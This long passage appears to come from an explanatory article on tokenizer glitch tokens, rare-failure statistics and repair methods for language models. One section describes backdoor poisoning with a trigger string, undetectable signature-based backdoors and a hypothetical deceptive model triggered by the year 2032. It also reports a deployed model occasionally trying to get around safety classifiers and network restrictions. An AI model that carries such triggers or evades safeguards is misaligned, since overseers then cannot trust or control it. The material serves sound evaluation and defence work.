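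Li, Deng and Nie tested nine models on programming tasks altered by 24 rules, which added spaces or changed the style of names. The average accuracy over the nine models changed by between −2.90 and +0.32 points, depending on the rule. The change was small for most rules, but gains and losses cancel in an average. If a change of format makes four answers out of 100 wrong and four others right, accuracy stays the same although eight results have changed. The study therefore also counted how often a result flipped in either direction among the programs that a rule had altered. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the strongest model tested, results flipped 6.09% of the time on average and up to 60% under a single rule.

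The 60% figure may come from a rule that altered only a few programs. The rules change the text as well as how it is split into tokens, so an unusual coding style could cause some of the flips. Splitting identical text in different ways would rule that out. Either way, a benchmark with one fixed format hides this variation from evaluators.

A space at the end of a prompt causes a different problem. Most vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so " Paris" is a single token. If a prompt ends with "Answer: ", including the space, the model would have to continue with "Paris" without the space, but in training it almost always saw the two as one token.

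In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the trailing space as one case of a prompt that stops partway through a token. They give another example in English, where Llama 3.2 1B assigns "g" a probability of only 0.002 after " natural language processin". The complete word " processing" has its own token, so the model had learned that the pieces " process" and "in" appear together only when the word ends differently.

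English prompts that end with a complete word and no space avoid the problem, but prompts in Chinese, German and code may not. The Chinese for "is a", 是一个, is a single token in some vocabularies, so a prompt that ends after the word 是 ("is") stops partway through that token. In seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. In code, the end of a punctuation mark fell inside a token more than half the time for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

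They then asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code, and supplied the start of the answer up to one of these boundaries. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the supplied text stopped at the end of a token, and larger models did no better. They didn't measure the effect of a trailing space separately. In a chat, a control marker normally follows the user's message, so the problem should mainly affect base models, code completion and tests that supply the start of the answer. Many glitch-token tests supply it, so evaluators should check where the supplied text ends.

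### Telling a misread name from a missing skill

Rare tokens and unusual splits make a wrong answer harder to interpret. The model misled by "fortawesome" describes the icon library correctly when the name is written "fort awesome", but a test of programming knowledge that used the first spelling would record that the model doesn't know the library. The scoring wrongly assumes that the model received the question as written.

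Base models' scores can be misleading in a similar way. In *Broken Tokens?*, base models given questions split into single characters replied with misspelled nonsense such as "haviin", which would score almost nothing on any test of writing or knowledge. But when asked only to repeat an unusually split word, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did so correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). The base model probably recognised the words but treated them as misspellings and continued in the same style.

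A paired design can separate the two kinds of error. The evaluator gives the model three versions of each task, one with the suspect name as the tokenizer splits it, one with the same name re-split, and one with a matched common name. The rest of the prompt keeps its canonical split, because re-splitting everything would lower the score for other reasons. The task should be one that works with any name, such as completing a function or looking up a value in a table. A question about what a product does is less suitable, because replacing the product's name changes the facts the model needs to know.

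The following numbers are invented. Two models each complete 200 functions in all three versions.

| | Suspect name | Same name, re-split | Matched common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 74% | 80% |
| Model B | 52% | 53% | 55% |

An ordinary benchmark would rate models A and B as equal, but they fail for different reasons. Model A can write these functions 80% of the time when it can read the name, and its score drops 28 points with the suspect names. Re-splitting those names recovers 22 of the points. Re-splitting the common names too would show whether re-splitting itself causes the remaining 6-point loss. Model B fails nearly as often with common names as with suspect ones, so it mostly lacks the skill to write the functions.

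Because each task appears in every version, the evaluator can compare results task by task. Suppose model A's 200 tasks divide as follows.

| | Re-split: right | Re-split: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect name: right | 96 | 8 |
| Suspect name: wrong | 52 | 44 |

Only the 60 tasks with different results provide evidence about the effect of the split. If the split made no difference, about 30 of them should have improved, with a standard deviation of √60/2, or 3.9. Instead, 52 did, which is more than five standard deviations higher. The gain of 22 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 29 points.

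The results should also include the eight tasks that got worse, since an overall gain can hide them. The evaluator should choose the new split before seeing any scores, because trying several and reporting the best would exaggerate the gain. For this reason, Tang and colleagues chose their replacements with one set of prompts and measured the results with another.

With a closed model, the evaluator may have to change how a name is split by adding a space or altering the format. The flips in *TokDrift* suggest that this may change some results by itself. The evaluator therefore needs to make the same change to the common names, and only the suspect names' gain beyond that of the common names counts as evidence that the model had misread them.

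### Where the risk is highest

Suspect names matter most where the result depends on an exact string, most clearly in code. Tang and colleagues found a glitch token in 7.6% of the HumanEval items they tested, compared with 0.6% to 2.7% in the other three benchmarks. The repair nevertheless changed no HumanEval results. HumanEval checks whether a function gives the right output, and a model can often work that out without handling every name correctly, as GPT-4 did with "atrigesimal". In a real project, the rest of the program can't find a function whose name is slightly wrong. Evaluators of coding models should therefore also check that a model keeps names unchanged when it edits a file or calls a function from another file.

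Product names and database fields carry a similar risk, though the evidence is less direct. Tang and colleagues say errors in either could spread to later steps, but they tested neither. The closest evidence is from their copying task, where the models reproduced only 39.5% of the sentences exactly before repair. A copying error can matter more in a database lookup than in ordinary text, because one wrong character usually returns nothing or the wrong record. Identifiers from shop software, such as "catentry", do end up in vocabularies. For a system that handles stock or customer records, the best test set is a sample of its own field names and product codes, run through the model's tokenizer to find the suspect ones.

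Specialist vocabulary deserves a similar check. When Sawada and Goyal compared splits of scientific texts, the texts whose splits changed most were often biomedical, with narrow jargon and rare terms. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that frequency-based vocabularies represent rare words, specialist terms and low-resource languages poorly, and that current evaluations miss under-trained embeddings. This is a position paper, so it is better support for deciding what to test than for estimating the size of the effect.

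In low-resource scripts, several of these problems can occur together. The tokenizer may split words into little more than single characters, some of the pieces may be partial-byte tokens, and the developers may have had little text in the language to train them on. A low score in Tamil or Amharic could then reflect poor reading, little knowledge of the subject or both. The matched common name is also harder to find, because even common words may not have their own token. Evaluators can instead ask the same questions in English and, separately, have the model copy the key names in the original script. If it answers correctly in English but can't copy the names, poor reading explains at least part of the low score.

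## What a safety evaluation can say about strings it did not test

A model can misread thousands of names with little effect on its benchmark average, because each name affects few questions. For safety, one failure may be enough to cause harm, so evaluators need to know whether a good result is evidence about strings they never tried.

### How much an evaluator can try

The following table shows how long it would take to try every string of a given length built from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, with one prompt per string.

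| Length in tokens | Number of strings | Time at 1,000 prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,256 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 190 days |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 67,000 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^40 years |

The counts in the table include many token sequences that the tokenizer never produces, so the number of strings a user could type is smaller. But one prompt tests a string in only one context, and a model may handle the same string differently in another.

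Evaluators can test longer strings exhaustively only when they have a reason to single out a small group, such as Llama 3.1's 71,000 pairs of tokens that share a character. They have to test a sample of the rest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts. If an evaluator draws n prompts independently, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

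(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The 3/n limit used earlier for tokens left off a shortlist comes from the rule of three in statistics. With no failures in 3,000 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, all 3,000 prompts would pass less than 5% of the time.

If the limit is 0.1%, a service that answers 10 million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the evaluator would have to run 30 million prompts without a failure. If a model passed on a million randomly chosen pairs of tokens, the limit would be three in a million, so about 49,000 of the 16.4 billion pairs could still be faulty.

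The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. If an evaluator writes 30 templates and fills each one in 100 ways, the 3,000 results may carry little more information than 30 independent ones, for which the limit is 10%.

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. A sample of English questions from a chat service can set that limit for other English questions from the service, but not for server logs, even if the model passed every question.

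### Why a clean sample says nothing about one rare string

Suppose a model always fails on a particular string that appears in one request in a billion. The string adds only one in a billion to the overall failure rate, so a correct upper limit of 0.1% on that rate does not rule out such a failure.

The chance that a sample of 3,000 requests contains the string is about 3,000/10⁹, or 0.0003%. A model that fails only on this string will therefore produce a clean result about 99.9997% of the time, compared with 100% for a model with no faults. Because these rates are nearly identical, a clean result provides practically no evidence about how the model handles the string.

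The evaluator would need about three billion requests to have a 95% chance of including the string by luck. An evaluator who already suspects the string can put it in a prompt directly. If the model passes 3,000 varied prompts that all contain the string, the evaluator can put an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate for that string in similar contexts.

If a model treats similar strings alike, then the fact that it passes a test on thousands of unusual strings is some evidence about the rest. That assumption is reasonable for most strings, but the rule of three doesn't justify it. Glitch tokens are a good reason to doubt it, since ChatGPT could repeat "TheNitroFan" but not "TheNitromeFan".

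The mix of inputs can also change after the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, even a very large sample of real requests would correctly show a failure rate near zero, but that rate would not predict how often the model fails in 2032.

### Forecasting the tail from a small sample

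An ordinary test records only whether each answer was good or bad. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues object that this ignores chance, because a model can give many answers to the same prompt and a harmful one may be among the rarest. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that safety training often makes bad answers improbable without removing them, so answers that are almost impossible to observe in testing will appear once the public uses the model. It describes research on such rare events as "still in its infancy".

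In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred in testing. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe after one try may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They then asked what the highest elicitation probability would be among many more queries.

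They converted each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the highest scores, they assumed a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is. If only one query in n has a score of ψ or more, then

log(1/n) = aψ + b

They found a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extended the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is 2/3, so the exponent goes from −6 to −4 and then to about −2.7.

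| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Besides the worst query, many low-risk queries can together pose a danger. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

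Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large.

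For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating many answers. In a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted when the worst probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. To test an ordinary setting without hostile users, the researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts for uses such as sales and medicine, and predicted how likely the worst one was to make the model choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error on individual questions was 5 percentage points.

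These results are useful for a model whose tendency to misbehave varies smoothly. However, Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, and they assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries.

A rare string can make the forecast wrong even when both conditions hold, because the method extends a curve and the failure on that string may not lie on it. If one query in a million in the invented example contains a string on which the model always fails, a sample of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Without it, the ten highest scores are the same as before, and so is the forecast of 6.5% for a million queries. But if the string appears among those million queries, the true worst probability is close to 100%.

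The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes another kind of extrapolation. It starts with an interpolated model, a blend in which the failure is common enough to measure, and extrapolates to the original model. The post warns that the relationship between the two is empirical and "may break in other settings". The method could test for a known behaviour with many fewer prompts, but the evaluator still needs prompts on which the blended model fails.

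### Estimating very small probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a more precisely defined problem. They specified a distribution of inputs and a target token, and estimated how often the model would give that token the highest score as the next token. They chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling is little help with such rare outputs, because a million inputs could easily produce no hits whether the probability was one in ten million or one in a trillion.

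To estimate the true probabilities, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions. This was practical because the models had only one, two or four layers. Even so, a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain.

Importance sampling is one way to do better. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution G that favours the target, then corrects for having favoured it. If P is the original distribution, the estimate is

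estimate = (1/n) Σ hit_i × P(x_i)/G(x_i)

where hit_i is 1 if input x_i produces the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one input in a million produces the target, and that G makes those inputs 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 sampled inputs will then be hits. Each counts as only 1/100,000, so the estimate is 100/(1,000 × 100,000), or one in a million.

The difficulty is finding a suitable G. If the search never finds an input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

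Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the internal vector from which the model scores the next token. It splits the vector for each input into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. Recombining parts from different inputs turns 1,000 recorded vectors into a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the target even if none of the originals did. This works well only if the two parts vary independently, which isn't generally true.

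Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling performed best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same small models but found that quadratic logit decomposition was the strongest of the existing methods, and that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Wu and Hilton used a score that gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator with a real problem wouldn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and they left the estimates unadjusted.

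The paper also introduced a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of typical internal vectors and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies the survivors, moves them slightly, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimated probability of the target is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. If 10% survive each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

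This method was usually more accurate than the older ones, but it depends on an approximate description of typical vectors. When that description was wrong about extreme values, some estimates were far too low.

The best choice therefore depends on which errors are worse. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is

loss = q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Quadratic logit decomposition does best on this loss because it tends to overestimate. When the loss penalizes errors in both directions about equally, the new method does better in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well in the two-layer one. For a safety decision, an overestimate is usually the better error, though an evaluator who keeps raising false alarms will waste time and lose credibility.

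These methods are far from being able to test a current chat model. They estimate the probability of a single output token in very small models, and they require an exactly specified input distribution. They also average over inputs, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate can be tiny when the model always fails on a string that makes up a trillionth of the distribution.

Angell and colleagues' method is closer to testing a known string, because it fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's answers to it are harmful. Parulekar and Liu explain that the method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and reweights the results as in importance sampling. An evaluator could use the method to study a suspicious string with fewer samples, but would first have to know which string to put in the prompt.

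### Accidental failures and planted ones

Accidental failures usually leave clues. An under-trained token may have an embedding row with a small norm, and a pair of partial-byte tokens is visible in the vocabulary. An attacker who plants a failure can choose a string with no such clues.

In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (October 2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models to output gibberish after a trigger string by adding poisoned documents to the training text. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the text. These models are much smaller than today's leading models, and gibberish is a simple behaviour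 to plant, so 250 documents may not be enough for larger models or more complex behaviours.

A trigger string works because training gave it a very specific meaning, whereas an under-trained token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails because training gave it too little. The trigger may consist of several common tokens with normal embedding rows, in which case a vocabulary audit would not detect it.

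Guessing the trigger is hopeless without further information. The trigger in this experiment was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, which is six characters long. There are 95⁶, or about 735 billion, six-character strings typeable on an English keyboard. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take 23 years, and the evaluator wouldn't know the trigger's length.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone could alter a classifier so that nobody with ordinary computing power could find the alteration by testing it on different inputs. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker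 wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input that reveals the difference would be as hard as forging a signature.

The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography. It shows that such a model can exist, so queries alone can't provide a general guarantee. It doesn't show that anyone has built a signature check into a language model, or that a model could learn one from poisoned documents. For some training methods, the backdoor can also stay hidden from people who inspect the weights, but those methods are much simpler than the ones developers use for language models.

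An evaluator who has the training text can find a fixed trigger string more easily than a signature check. The 250 documents all contain the trigger, so a search for strings that repeatedly come before gibberish might expose it. An evaluator who has only the finished model has to say that the tests can't rule out a planted trigger.

Estimating probabilities doesn't remove this problem. Wu and Hilton discuss a case in which a model's bad behaviour depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number that looks random. No practical search will find an input that gives one particular number. But someone who understood the mechanism could work out how rarely a random input would give that number, and the answer might be one in 2²⁵⁶. That estimate would be reassuring if inputs were random, but not if someone already had an input that triggered the behaviour.

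### What current safety tests cover

Safety tests rarely single out unusual strings. Tang and colleagues found that three models gave unsafe answers to an average of 23.4% of harmful requests containing glitch tokens, and to 6.1% after the repair. The drop is good evidence that the tokens mattered, because the models received the same text both times. But they give no rate for comparable requests without glitch tokens, so we can't tell how these figures compare with the models' usual rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

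A standard test could also easily leave out almost empty messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, three days before users began posting the model's invented replies to such messages. The card covers harmful requests, mental health, political bias, malicious use of agents and many other topics, but its table of contents has no heading for empty or malformed input. Anthropic may still have tried such messages as part of a broader test, such as its automated behavioural audit.

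The card reports tests both with and without a system prompt. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. The invented replies also appeared without a system prompt, so the tests without one could have revealed them if they had included the right message.

Finding the behaviour would not have taken many attempts either, since a message of three dashes alone usually produced an invented document. Because the behaviour was rare across all messages, sampling more ordinary requests would have been a very inefficient way to find it. Whether it belongs in a safety evaluation is debatable, since an unwanted short story does little harm. It is still a useful warning that users can quickly find inputs that a long evaluation may not have covered.

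Monitoring a model in use can catch failures that a fixed test would miss. In its internal monitoring of Opus 5, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 3,000 prompts would have only a 26% chance of showing at least one.

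Jones and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with their forecasts. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and predict how much longer the model could run at low risk. Because the data would come from actual use, the forecasts would be less vulnerable to a change in the mix of requests. A failure caused by a single rare string could still occur without warning.

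### Whether rare strings matter in use

A sensible objection is that most rare strings never occur. If a string appears in one request in a trillion, a service with a billion requests a day will receive it about once every three years. When the likely result is a garbled name that may not even affect the answer, testing that string isn't worth much effort.

Rare strings can together cause frequent failures because there are so many of them. If a model fails on a million different strings, and each one reaches a service about once every 1,000 days, the service will receive one of them about 1,000 times a day. An evaluator can put an upper bound on this combined rate by testing the model on a large enough random sample of real requests. For a chat service, that bound may be all the evaluator needs to know about accidental failures.

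The reply is much weaker for agents, which read far more text per task, including web pages, logs and code as well as messages from people. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10 million belongs to a string the model mishandles. A 500-token chat message then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing such a string. An agent that reads two million tokens during a task has an 18% chance of encountering at least one.

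Agents also read more crash reports, code and other text where odd strings are common. An agent that misreads an identifier in a log could restart the wrong server or delete the wrong record, whereas a person in a chat would probably notice the wrong name and ask again.

Someone who knows a trigger string can also put it on a web page or in a public code file that an agent might read, so the string's frequency in past requests no longer predicts how often an agent will encounter it. The system card reports that Opus 5 became better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in such material. That is relevant, but a trigger string doesn't have to look like an instruction, so a model that ignores hidden instructions could still react to it.

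To test an agent, the evaluator should therefore draw the sample from the material the agent will read. If a company plans to use an agent on its server logs, 3,000 randomly chosen passages from those logs are a better test than 3,000 questions from users. If the agent fails on none of them, the company can say that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of such passages. If the company later connects the agent to the web, it needs a new sample.

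## Repairing the tokens and checking the repair

The surest way to deal with an under-trained token is to keep it out of the vocabulary, but a developer can do that only before training. After training, someone has to change the model or its input and check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

### Keeping bad tokens out of the vocabulary

The obvious precaution is to build the tokenizer on the model's training text, cleaned the same way for both uses. GPT-NeoX's few failures support this, but an experiment by Chizhov and colleagues suggests that using the same source isn't always enough. They collected 56 GB of code in 18 programming languages, built a tokenizer with 32,768 entries on a random 0.25% of the files, and trained a small model on the full collection. Of the 646 tokens that looked least trained, 640 failed Land and Bartolo's 1% test.

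The sample probably explains much of this, because it contains only about 140 MB of text, so names from a single project can enter the vocabulary. Suppose a name occurs 1,000 times in one sampled file and nowhere else. The model's training data contains the same 1,000 occurrences in 400 times as much text, so the name is 400 times rarer there than in the tokenizer's sample.

Chizhov and colleagues therefore changed how BPE chooses its next merge. Ordinary BPE takes the pair with the highest count, F. Their best version takes the pair with the highest score:

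score = F × log R × L

R is the number of code repositories that contain the pair, and L is the number of programming languages. A pair found in only one repository scores zero, because log 1 = 0.

We can see the effect in the earlier toy example by counting each document as a repository and leaving out L. The pair "jo" + "m" occurs nine times but in only one forum log, so its score is 0. If the three occurrences of "that" come from two documents, the pair "a" + "t" scores 3 × log 2, or about 2.1. BPE would then merge the pieces of "that" and leave "jomu" in pieces.

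| Rule for choosing merges | Failures among 646 tokens |
|---|---|
| F (ordinary BPE) | 640 |
| F × log(R + 1) | 202 |
| F × L | 151 |
| F × log R | 72 |
| F, skipping pairs found in fewer than four languages | 52 |
| F × log R × L | 44 |

For widely used pairs, log(R + 1) and log R are almost equal. The main difference is that log R rules out pairs from a single repository, and this alone cuts the failures from 202 to 72. The true improvement over ordinary BPE may be larger than measured, because nearly every token on the ordinary BPE model's shortlist failed and the 2% cutoff probably excluded others that would have failed too.

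The change seems to do little harm. On code from newer repositories, the best version fits slightly more text into each token than ordinary BPE (3.64 bytes against 3.62). The ordinary vocabulary compressed text just as well without the 2,000 tokens that looked least trained, so those entries were wasted. But the models had only 100 million parameters, and the experiments covered only code. For ordinary prose, Chizhov and colleagues suggest counting documents or books instead of repositories, and leaving out L because human languages differ too much.

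Most of the remaining failures are leftover fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve", which can't be excluded by counting repositories. The PickyBPE method removes such fragments while building the vocabulary, but it needs a different procedure for splitting text. In Chizhov and colleagues' comparison, that procedure took more than 100 times as long as ordinary BPE, though they note the time depends on the implementation.

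Developers can also keep the fragments and make sure they appear during training. BPE-Dropout randomly skips some merges while the model trains, so the same word is split in different ways. If the tokenizer skipped the last merge in "jomu" 10% of the time, the fragment "jom" would appear about 100 times in 1,000 occurrences of the name. BPE-Dropout can't help a token whose string is missing from the training text. Tang and colleagues cite it as a way to make models more tolerant of unusual splits, which isn't direct evidence that it prevents glitch tokens.

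*MUTANT* changes what the last part of the vocabulary contains. It compares two tokenizers that share their first 180,000 entries. One fills the remaining 20,000 or so with more word pieces, and the other fills them with common phrases such as "in the morning". The researchers trained a model with each tokenizer and, for each one, listed up to 400 tokens whose embeddings were closest to those of unused dummy tokens. Far fewer phrases than extra word pieces appeared on these lists.

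This result is weaker than the one for code because *MUTANT* reports only embedding distances and doesn't confirm the failures by prompting. The lists also have a fixed length, so if fewer of the last 20,000 entries appear on them, more of the shared entries must take their places. The comparison is therefore evidence that phrases are a better use of those 20,000 entries, but it doesn't measure how many under-trained tokens either vocabulary has in total. Phrase tokens may also make unfinished tokens more common, since a prompt that stops after "in the" could stop partway through "in the morning".

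### Four ways to repair a finished model

GlitchProber corrects a model's activations while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues record the range of MLP activations that normal tokens produce, then move a glitch token's activations closer to that range. The method needs access to the model's internal layers on every request, which slows down replies.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens. It tries several proportions and keeps a mixture only if the model then handles the token correctly. The edited model runs as fast as before, but if it has tied embeddings, the edit also changes how it scores that token as a possible output.

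*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small trained component that a gate switches on only for inputs that need it. The component uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix's original values fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, thin matrices of 4,096 × 4 and 4 × 4,096 add only 32,768. The additions make up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters.

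After the tokenizer splits a text, GlitchPatch replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same bytes. It leaves the model and the tokenizer unchanged. The provider needs to control the token IDs that enter the model but doesn't need to control the model's weights.

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on the ten models whose glitch tokens they had counted. They considered a token fixed if the model passed the repetition, spelling and length tests after the repair.

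| Repair | Average share fixed | Normal tokens broken, out of 1.58 million | Average time to prepare | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The preparation times are for eight A100 processors. The delay for GlitchPatch is based on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token it replaces. On those requests, the delay was between 0.3% and 0.7% in three models.

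The developers of GlitchPatch ran this comparison and chose the settings for the rival methods, which did better in their own papers. Zhang and colleagues reported an average repair rate of 50.1% for GlitchProber, and Fan and colleagues reported 86.9% for GlitchCleaner, slightly more than GlitchPatch achieved here. Those papers tested other sets of models, so their numbers can't be used to rank the methods. The broader definition of a glitch token doesn't explain GlitchProber's lower rate here, because GlitchProber repaired only 22.9% even when Tang and colleagues counted repetition failures alone. A test by researchers who developed none of these methods would be more convincing.

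A more drastic option is to replace the whole vocabulary. *MUTANT* did this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. If a new token had no counterpart in the old vocabulary, its starting embedding was the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that spelled it, so a new token for "fortawesome" could start halfway between "fort" and "awesome". *MUTANT* then trained only the embeddings and the output layer on 40 billion tokens. The average score stayed at 0.34 on English benchmarks and fell from 0.58 to 0.57 on Indian-language ones. These scores don't show whether the new vocabulary had fewer glitch tokens, and the extra training is a lot of work if the aim is only to fix a list of known failures.

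### Why deleting a merge makes things worse

The simplest way to stop a tokenizer from producing a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it. The string then enters the model as smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues did this for every glitch token in two models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.8% | 40.7% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Share of vocabulary failing, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
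| Share of vocabulary failing, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Both models ended up with more failures than before, because normal tokens greatly outnumber glitch tokens. In Llama, the deletion fixed about 8,100 of 22,026 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 of 106,230 normal ones.

The damage comes from how BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token and also a step in building "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure", so the longer word broke into three tokens and failed.

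Deleting the merges one or two levels further down didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens. In Llama, the share fixed fell from 36.8% to 33.1% at the second level and rose to 37.8% at the third. In Qwen, it rose to 44.2% and then fell to 38.6%. The damage to normal tokens increased at every level in both models. So different tokens need different splits, and the new split should apply only where the glitch token itself appears in the input.

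### How GlitchPatch chooses a split

GlitchPatch avoids damaging "Infrastructure" by acting after the tokenizer has finished. It replaces "rastructure" only where it appears as a separate token. The tokenized form of "Infrastructure" doesn't contain that token, so GlitchPatch leaves the word unchanged.

To find replacements, GlitchPatch searches for every way to spell the token's bytes with normal vocabulary entries. An 11-letter string such as "fortawesome" has 10 gaps between letters, and each gap can be a boundary or not, so there are at most 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, alternatives to the single token. The actual number is usually much smaller because each piece must be in the vocabulary and have passed all three tests. A replacement can add at most eight tokens.

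The search goes beyond the pieces that BPE merged to make the token. Restricting it to those pieces lowered the share of tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.5% to 73.8%.

Testing every split in full would take too long, so GlitchPatch first gives each split p a rough score:

J(p) = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02Δ

Here f(v) is the share of three short tests that the piece v fails, f(u, v) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Lower scores are better. Dropping the term for neighbouring pieces lowered the share of tokens fixed in Qwen by 5.8 percentage points. Two pieces can each pass the tests alone but fail side by side, so repairing a rare token can create a rare sequence of common tokens.

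The eight splits with the lowest scores go on to fuller tests. Each must first pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. GlitchPatch then compares the survivors on 12 further prompts, using this formula:

U = N_fix/m − κ(N_reg/m₊) − λ(Δ/B)

The model is tested on m = 12 prompts, and m₊ is the number it passed with the original token. N_fix is the number of failures that the new split corrects, and N_reg is the number of passes that it turns into failures. At most B = 8 tokens can be added. The penalty for new failures, κ, is 2, and the penalty for length, λ, is 0.02.

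Suppose the model passes 5 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and two candidate splits each add one token. The first split corrects six failures and breaks nothing, so its utility is 6/12 − 0.0025, or about 0.50. The second corrects all seven failures but breaks one earlier pass, so its utility is 7/12 − 2 × 1/5 − 0.0025, or about 0.18. The model passes 11 prompts with either split, but GlitchPatch chooses the first because it preserves all five earlier passes.

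The best split must have a utility above 0.05 and then pass all four prompts in a final set. If it fails one, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, since repeated attempts would make it easier to pass by luck. A successful split goes into a table of replacements, which is all the running system needs.

If the model fails all 12 prompts with the original token, m₊ is zero and the formula's second term is undefined. GlitchPatch then leaves the token unchanged, even though it is among the worst affected. This happened to only about 0.1% of Qwen's glitch tokens, and treating the second term as zero would be an easy fix.

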